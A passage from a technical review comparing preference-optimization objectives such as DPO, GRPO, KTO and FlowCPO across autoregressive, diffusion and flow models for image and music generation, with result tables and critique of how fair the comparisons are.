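| C | 0.0 | 0.05 | 0.07 | −1.41 | +0.33 |

GRPO makes image A even more dominant. TMPO moves probability from A to B, an image almost as good as A. It also slightly favours C, the worst image, because C has less than its target share of probability.

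Li and colleagues prove that the average of these advantages, weighted by the target shares, equals the forward KL divergence within the group. The result covers only the sampled paths, so it can't restore a composition that none of them reaches. A path's density is also a poor guide to how common an image is. When an update begins, the policy is still the one that generated the paths, so differences in their log-densities depend only on the size of the random noise each one received. Two paths can therefore have equal densities even if one leads to a common composition and the other to a rare one.

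To save time, the method generates its paths as a tree. They share the early steps, then split into three at each of three branch points, giving 27 images per prompt. The table shows the results of training FLUX.1-dev on PickScore. All the GRPO-based baselines used a KL penalty.

| Model | PickScore | ImageReward | Latent diversity | Feature diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.60 | 1.12 | −0.056 | 0.214 |
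| Flow-GRPO | 24.21 | 1.60 | −0.107 | 0.209 |
| MixGRPO | 23.93 | 1.62 | −0.232 | 0.183 |
| TreeGRPO | 23.66 | 1.58 | −0.284 | 0.176 |
| GARDO | 23.96 | 1.57 | −0.060 | 0.212 |
| TMPO | 24.28 | 1.61 | 0.204 | 0.252 |

Both diversity scores compare every pair among ten images for the same prompt. Latent diversity is the average logarithm of the distance between the images' compressed versions, so it responds to differences in layout and colour. Feature diversity is one minus the cosine similarity of the images' features in DINOv2, an image-recognition network, and responds more to content.

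TMPO matched the best rewards and had the highest diversity. Its typical latent distance was 36% larger than Flow-GRPO's. It also had the most diverse images on GenEval and text rendering, and its lead in feature diversity over the next-best model averaged 9.1% across the three tasks. TMPO took 68 seconds per iteration on PickScore, compared with 109 for Flow-GRPO.

When Li and colleagues used 27 independent paths instead of a tree, latent diversity was still 0.173, so the tree isn't the source of the variety. Each iteration took 124 seconds with independent paths, however. When they matched probabilities at each denoising step instead of over whole paths, diversity fell to 0.012 and ImageReward to 1.14.

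It is less clear how much of the added variety is useful. Li and colleagues interpret a negative latent score as a sign of collapse, but by that standard FLUX.1-dev had already collapsed before any reward training. TMPO's images are also more varied than the original model's on both measures, so the method added variety beyond what was already there. Artifacts and irrelevant details can also increase the distance between images. Neural networks produced both the rewards and the diversity scores, so the comparison doesn't show whether people would notice or prefer the extra variety.

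## Do the same objectives work when only the model class changes?

DPO, GRPO and the KL penalty now appear under the same names in papers on text, images, music, speech and robots. This can mean that researchers can write the formula for another class of model, that training with it improves that model's scores, or that it improves them as much as in the original class, with the same side effects. Evidence for one of these claims is easy to mistake for evidence for another.

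The DPO formula is easy to write for other model classes. Ma and colleagues write the loss for images with the same $\pi_\theta(y\mid c)$ as for text, although a diffusion model cannot in practice compute that probability for a finished image. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) treats DPO and GRPO as the offline and online forms of one family and lists examples of such training on autoregressive, diffusion and mixed image generators. Training has also raised scores in all of these fields, including LLaDA 1.5's on school mathematics and FlowPRO's on a task with pen caps. It is much harder to tell whether the gains and side effects are comparable.

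### What a fair test needs

An experiment on this question would use the same task, preference data and judge for an autoregressive model and a diffusion model. The models should be similar in size and starting quality, since a weaker model has more to gain. Each model needs its own settings, because a $\beta$ that suits token probabilities will not suit denoising errors, and the developers should spend equal effort tuning both. The evaluation has to measure more than the training reward, or it will miss a loss of variety.

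Training two models on the same stored pairs can favor one of them, because the pairs probably come from a generator that resembles one model more than the other. For example, supervised fine-tuning on the preferred images in Pick-a-Pic helped SD1.5 much more than SDXL. If each model generates its own candidates instead, neither has this advantage, but they no longer learn from the same pairs, so a careful experiment would try both approaches.

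Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans (2026), in *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio*, describe a similar problem with published music systems. The systems differ in data, scale and evaluation, so comparing them cannot establish which design change produced a gain.

### One recipe on two music generators

The closest test also comes from music. *Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied DPO to MusicGen-small, an autoregressive model with 300 million parameters, and ACE-Step v1, a flow-matching model with 3.5 billion. Each model generated six clips for each of 4,416 captions. An audio-language model, which takes in sound and text, scored every clip from 0 to 10 on seven qualities, such as rhythm, production and fit to the caption. A program ranked the clips for each caption by their weighted average score and paired each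 of the top two with each of the bottom two, leaving out pairs whose scores were close.

MusicGen and ACE-Step therefore train on different preference pairs, although they share the captions, the rubric and the ranking rule. The likelihoods also differ. MusicGen's loss uses exact token log-probabilities, averaged over the clip. When clips are the same length, averaging is equivalent to summing with a smaller $\beta$. At 1,600 tokens per clip, a $\beta$ of 0.5 on the average equals about 0.0003 on the usual sum. ACE-Step's loss is the flow version of Diffusion-DPO and measures the errors at one random timestep.

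For comparison, the researchers also ranked the clips by a single automatic score. CLAP measures fit to the caption, SongEval predicts musicians' ratings, and Audiobox predicts audio quality. The table shows how DPO changed each score.

| Clips ranked by | MusicGen: CLAP | SongEval | Audiobox | ACE-Step: CLAP | SongEval | Audiobox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP | +0.013 | +0.051 | −0.187 | −0.004 | +0.005 | −0.008 |
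| SongEval | +0.005 | +0.195 | −0.345 | −0.002 | −0.002 | −0.005 |
| Audiobox | −0.019 | −0.053 | +0.584 | +0.001 | −0.003 | +0.002 |
| Rubric, Music Flamingo | +0.006 | +0.010 | +0.035 | +0.001 | +0.001 | −0.010 |
| Rubric, Qwen2-Audio | +0.005 | +0.022 | +0.032 | +0.003 | +0.013 | −0.005 |
| Rubric, Qwen3-Omni | +0.001 | +0.003 | +0.031 | +0.003 | +0.009 | +0.014 |
| *Score before training* | 0.23 | 2.2 | 6.5 | 0.18 | 2.2 | 6.3 |

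Training on preferences judged by Audiobox score alone raised MusicGen's Audiobox score by 0.58 and lowered its other two scores. The same approach barely changed any of ACE-Step's scores.

The rubric results are less clear-cut. MusicGen improved on all three measures with every rater, while ACE-Step did so only with Qwen3-Omni. But no gain exceeded about 2.5% of the starting score, and with Qwen3-Omni as the rater, ACE-Step gained more than MusicGen on CLAP and SongEval.

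The model class may not have caused these differences. ACE-Step is more than ten times as large as MusicGen and generated 30-second clips, while MusicGen's lasted eight seconds. ACE-Step's Qwen2-Audio run had 30 preference pairs, compared with 650 for MusicGen. Two of ACE-Step's rubric runs used a $\beta$ of 500 and the third used 0.5. If the winner's and loser's changes in error differ by 0.001, these settings give margins of 0.5 and 0.0005. When margins are as small as 0.0005, all pairs have nearly the same weight, so the loss no longer emphasizes pairs that the policy ranks wrongly.

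ACE-Step did have room to improve. With Qwen3-Omni's rubric scores as the reward, DiffusionNFT raised the model's Audiobox score by 0.42, about 30 times as much as DPO had, and its CLAP and SongEval scores by two to three times as much. But several things changed at once, because DiffusionNFT trains on fresh clips and uses the scores directly, and its raters had a more detailed prompt. Wang and colleagues suspect that DPO's single-timestep surrogate partly explains its smaller gains, but acknowledge that they did not isolate the cause. They could not run the same comparison on MusicGen because DiffusionNFT needs a diffusion or flow model.

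Seven listeners also compared clips from the best DiffusionNFT model with clips from the original model, and preferred the DiffusionNFT clips in 36 of 52 comparisons (69%). The paper concludes that the improvement is audible. That is likely, but the 95% interval, which allows for differences between captions and between listeners, runs from 48% to 89%.

The results depended on how the reward was obtained. When Music Flamingo rated all seven qualities in one request, it gave all seven the same number on more than 98% of clips, and DiffusionNFT training on those ratings lowered all three of ACE-Step's scores. Training on ratings from a separate request for each quality raised all three scores. For qualities that a program can measure, ACE-Step learned much more from the measurement than from the rubric. The share of clips in the requested key rose from 4% to 13% with a key detector as the reward,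 but stayed at 4–5%, about chance level, with the rubric.

### Image generators

For images, there seems to be no controlled comparison of DPO or GRPO on an autoregressive model and a diffusion model, so the available figures come from separate papers. *STAGE* (2025) used GRPO to train Janus-Pro, an autoregressive image model, and raised its GenEval score from 0.78 to 0.86, or to 0.89 with the paper's own changes to GRPO. Flow-GRPO raised the GenEval score of SD3.5-M, a flow model, from 0.63 to 0.95. These results are poor evidence that GRPO suits flow models better, because Janus-Pro started higher and the training settings differed. Plain GRPO also made some of Janus-Pro's images of text look worse than before training. Flow-GRPO damaged image quality too when it had no KL penalty, but the two papers measure the damage differently.

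Other studies don't fully answer this question. *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* (2025) compares DPO with GRPO on autoregressive image generation, so it varies the objective rather than the model class. *Expand and Prune* (2025) applies one variant of GRPO to the diffusion model Stable Diffusion v1.4 and the flow model SD3.5-M. In the standard setting for SD3.5-M, the variant starts 48 images per prompt and drops all but 12 partway through denoising. Both models generate images by removing noise, so the experiment can't show whether the variant would work on an autoregressive model.

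*MAR-GRPO* (2026) provides a more direct clue because its generator combines an autoregressive part with a diffusion decoder. Ordinary GRPO was unstable on this generator, and freezing the decoder made training steadier. Using several diffusion runs to reduce the decoder's randomness improved the images further. This suggests that the diffusion part caused the instability, although freezing any large part of a network can also make training steadier.

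### Kahneman-Tversky optimization across model classes

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) has reached at least four kinds of generator, and its formula shows what each one had to change. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the original version for language models, which amounts to

$$\lambda\Big(1-\sigma\big(\beta s\,[r-z]\big)\Big),\qquad r=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},\qquad z=\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

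As in the version for LLaDA, $s$ is +1 for a good output and −1 for a bad one, and $\lambda$ weights the two classes. The reference point $z$ separates gains from losses. With $\beta=1$ and $z=2$, a good answer with a log-ratio of 3 has a loss of 0.27, and one with a log-ratio of 1 has a loss of 0.73, although both have become more likely.

For images, both $r$ and $z$ need surrogates. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) introduced Diffusion-KTO, which learns from likes and dislikes of single images. The paper also tested different utility functions in place of the sigmoid. At an input of −4, the sigmoid's slope is only 0.018, so an example that the policy handles very badly has little influence. With $\log\sigma$, which DPO uses, the slope is 0.98, so that example would count heavily. The Kahneman-Tversky function worked best, but the paper leaves the choice of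 function open. Training improved the images and their match to the prompt, according to both human judges and automatic measures.

For LLaDA, Jindal and colleagues replaced $r$ with a difference between ELBOs and $z$ with the batch average. Kotoge and Sasaki needed no surrogate because speech tokens have exact probabilities. However, they applied the loss to individual tokens to find the mispronounced word.

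KTO therefore improved scores in every class, but the studies used different tasks, data and judges, so the sizes of the gains can't be compared. Much of the benefit may also depend more on the data than on the model class. In the Japanese speech experiment, single labels helped mainly because few sentences yielded a pair. They wouldn't have that advantage on a dataset that already consists of pairs.

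### Moving a learned preference to another model

Developers can also try to transfer what one model has learned, instead of training the next model with the same formula. Xie, Zhang and Gong (2026), in *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, take a small flow model before and after reward training and use the difference to steer a larger, untrained model while it generates. Their method, AlignGraft, starts from the same result as DPO: after training with a KL penalty, the log-ratio between the two versions equals the reward divided by $\beta$, plus a constant. They multiply the large model's distribution by this ratio:

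$$p^*(x_0)\propto p_{\text{large}}(x_0)\left[\frac{p_{\text{small}}^{\text{trained}}(x_0)}{p_{\text{small}}(x_0)}\right]^w$$

The score and the velocity of a flow model are related by the same linear formula for every model with the same noising process. Applying the ratio at each noise level therefore gives a simple rule, in which all the factors of $t$ cancel:

$$v^*=v_{\text{large}}+w\,\big(v_{\text{small}}^{\text{trained}}-v_{\text{small}}\big)$$

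If the large model predicts a velocity of 0.40, the small model predicts 0.35 before training and 0.38 after it, and $w$ is 2, the sampler uses 0.46. This resembles the preference guidance of Jiang and colleagues, except that it trains the small model and steers the large one.

In the table, the "guide" is the model that received reward training, and the "host" is the model it steers. HPS is an automatic preference score.

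| Guide → host | Score | Guide before | Guide after | Host alone | Host steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Medium → Large | GenEval | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| SD3.5 Medium → Large | HPS | 0.300 | 0.332 | 0.307 | 0.336 |
| FLUX.1-dev → FLUX.1-Krea | HPS | 0.309 | 0.346 | 0.305 | 0.331 |
| Wan-Fun 1.3B → 14B (video) | HPS | 0.224 | 0.278 | 0.229 | 0.284 |

The preference clearly transferred, even between models that differ tenfold in size. On GenEval, steering raised the large model's score for positioning objects from 0.28 to 0.91. But the small trained model still scored higher overall. Xie and colleagues did not train the large model directly, so the table doesn't show how close steering comes to the benefit of direct training. All the scores come from automatic metrics.

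The derivation is exact for the rule at one noise level but only approximate for the finished image. At a noisy state, the guide's ratio reflects the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the images the guide could still produce. Suppose $e^{r/\beta}$ is 5 for an image with the right number of giraffes and 1 for any other, and that from that state the guide would get the number right 20% of the time and the host 60%. The guide's average is then 1.8 and the host's is 3.4. The steering depends on how the average changes from one state to the next, and the two models' averages may change differently. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this approximation and argue that it is valid where the models produce similar images.

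The reward's flaws also transfer. Most scores peaked at a moderate $w$ and then fell. Strong steering from the PickScore guide produced gaudy colours, and the GenEval guide put objects on a plain white background. The method also needs both the original and trained versions of the guide, and two extra predictions at every step.

AlignGraft works only if the models share a compressed image format, text encoders and a noising process, so it cannot transfer a preference from a flow model to an autoregressive one. A close counterpart for language models adjusts a larger model's token scores using the difference between a small model's scores before and after tuning. The same idea works in both model classes, but the signal learned in one class cannot be used in the other.

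### A common theory for flow models

Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *FlowCPO*, try to explain how the objectives for flow models are related. They convert the reward into a probability that a person approves of an image. This divides the reference model's output into a distribution of approved images, $\pi^+$, and one of rejected images, $\pi^-$. Maximizing the expected reward is then equivalent to minimizing

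$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^+)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^-)$$

Suppose the reference model produces two images equally often, and people approve of the first image 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time. Then $\pi^+$ gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and $\pi^-$ the reverse. Under this objective, where lower scores are better, a policy that matches $\pi^+$ scores −0.83, while one that always produces the first image scores −1.39. Without a separate penalty, the objective therefore favours collapse onto the first image.

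FlowCPO reverses both divergences and adds them:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^+\,\|\,\pi_\theta^+)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^-\,\|\,\pi_\theta^-)$$

The two model distributions come from velocities on opposite sides of an older model copy's velocity, as in DiffusionNFT. Stored examples can stand in for $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$, so training needs no new samples. When $\lambda=1$, the practical loss is DiffusionNFT's two-part loss with every stored winner scored 1 and every loser scored 0.

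When SD3.5-M was trained on pairs it had generated itself, it scored 0.84 on GenEval with FlowCPO, 0.81 with the flow version of DPO and 0.75 with imitation of the winners. When the pairs came from other models, the scores were 0.70, 0.65 and 0.68 respectively, and imitation had the best ImageReward score, at 1.12 against 1.02 for FlowCPO. The source of the pairs can therefore change which objective looks best even when the model stays the same.

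The theory classifies objectives by the direction of the divergence and by whether training uses fresh samples, but these two properties leave a lot unexplained. Flow-GRPO and online DPO would fall into the same category, yet Flow-GRPO did much better in Liu and colleagues' comparison. Han and colleagues place AWM and DiffusionNFT in opposite categories, but both lost general image quality in the text-rendering comparison when run without guidance.

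Papers differ on whether DPO for diffusion and flow models is a forward-KL or reverse-KL method. Han and colleagues call DPO for flow models an implicit reverse-KL method, while Li and colleagues derived DMPO from the claim that Diffusion-DPO minimizes the forward KL divergence. Both descriptions have some basis, because DPO starts from a reward objective with a reverse-KL penalty and then fits the policy to stored data.

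The theory also doesn't guarantee stable training. FlowCPO diverged at $\lambda=10$, even though its loss cannot fall below zero. Han and colleagues contrast this lower bound with a simplified DPO loss that can fall without limit, but the usual logistic DPO loss cannot fall below zero either. The link between FlowCPO's loss and the divergences is an upper bound with an unknown constant, so it cannot predict how large a gain will be. All the training runs used SD3.5-M. The paper doesn't include an autoregressive model, which would be a natural second test because it could compute the likelihoods in these divergences exactly.
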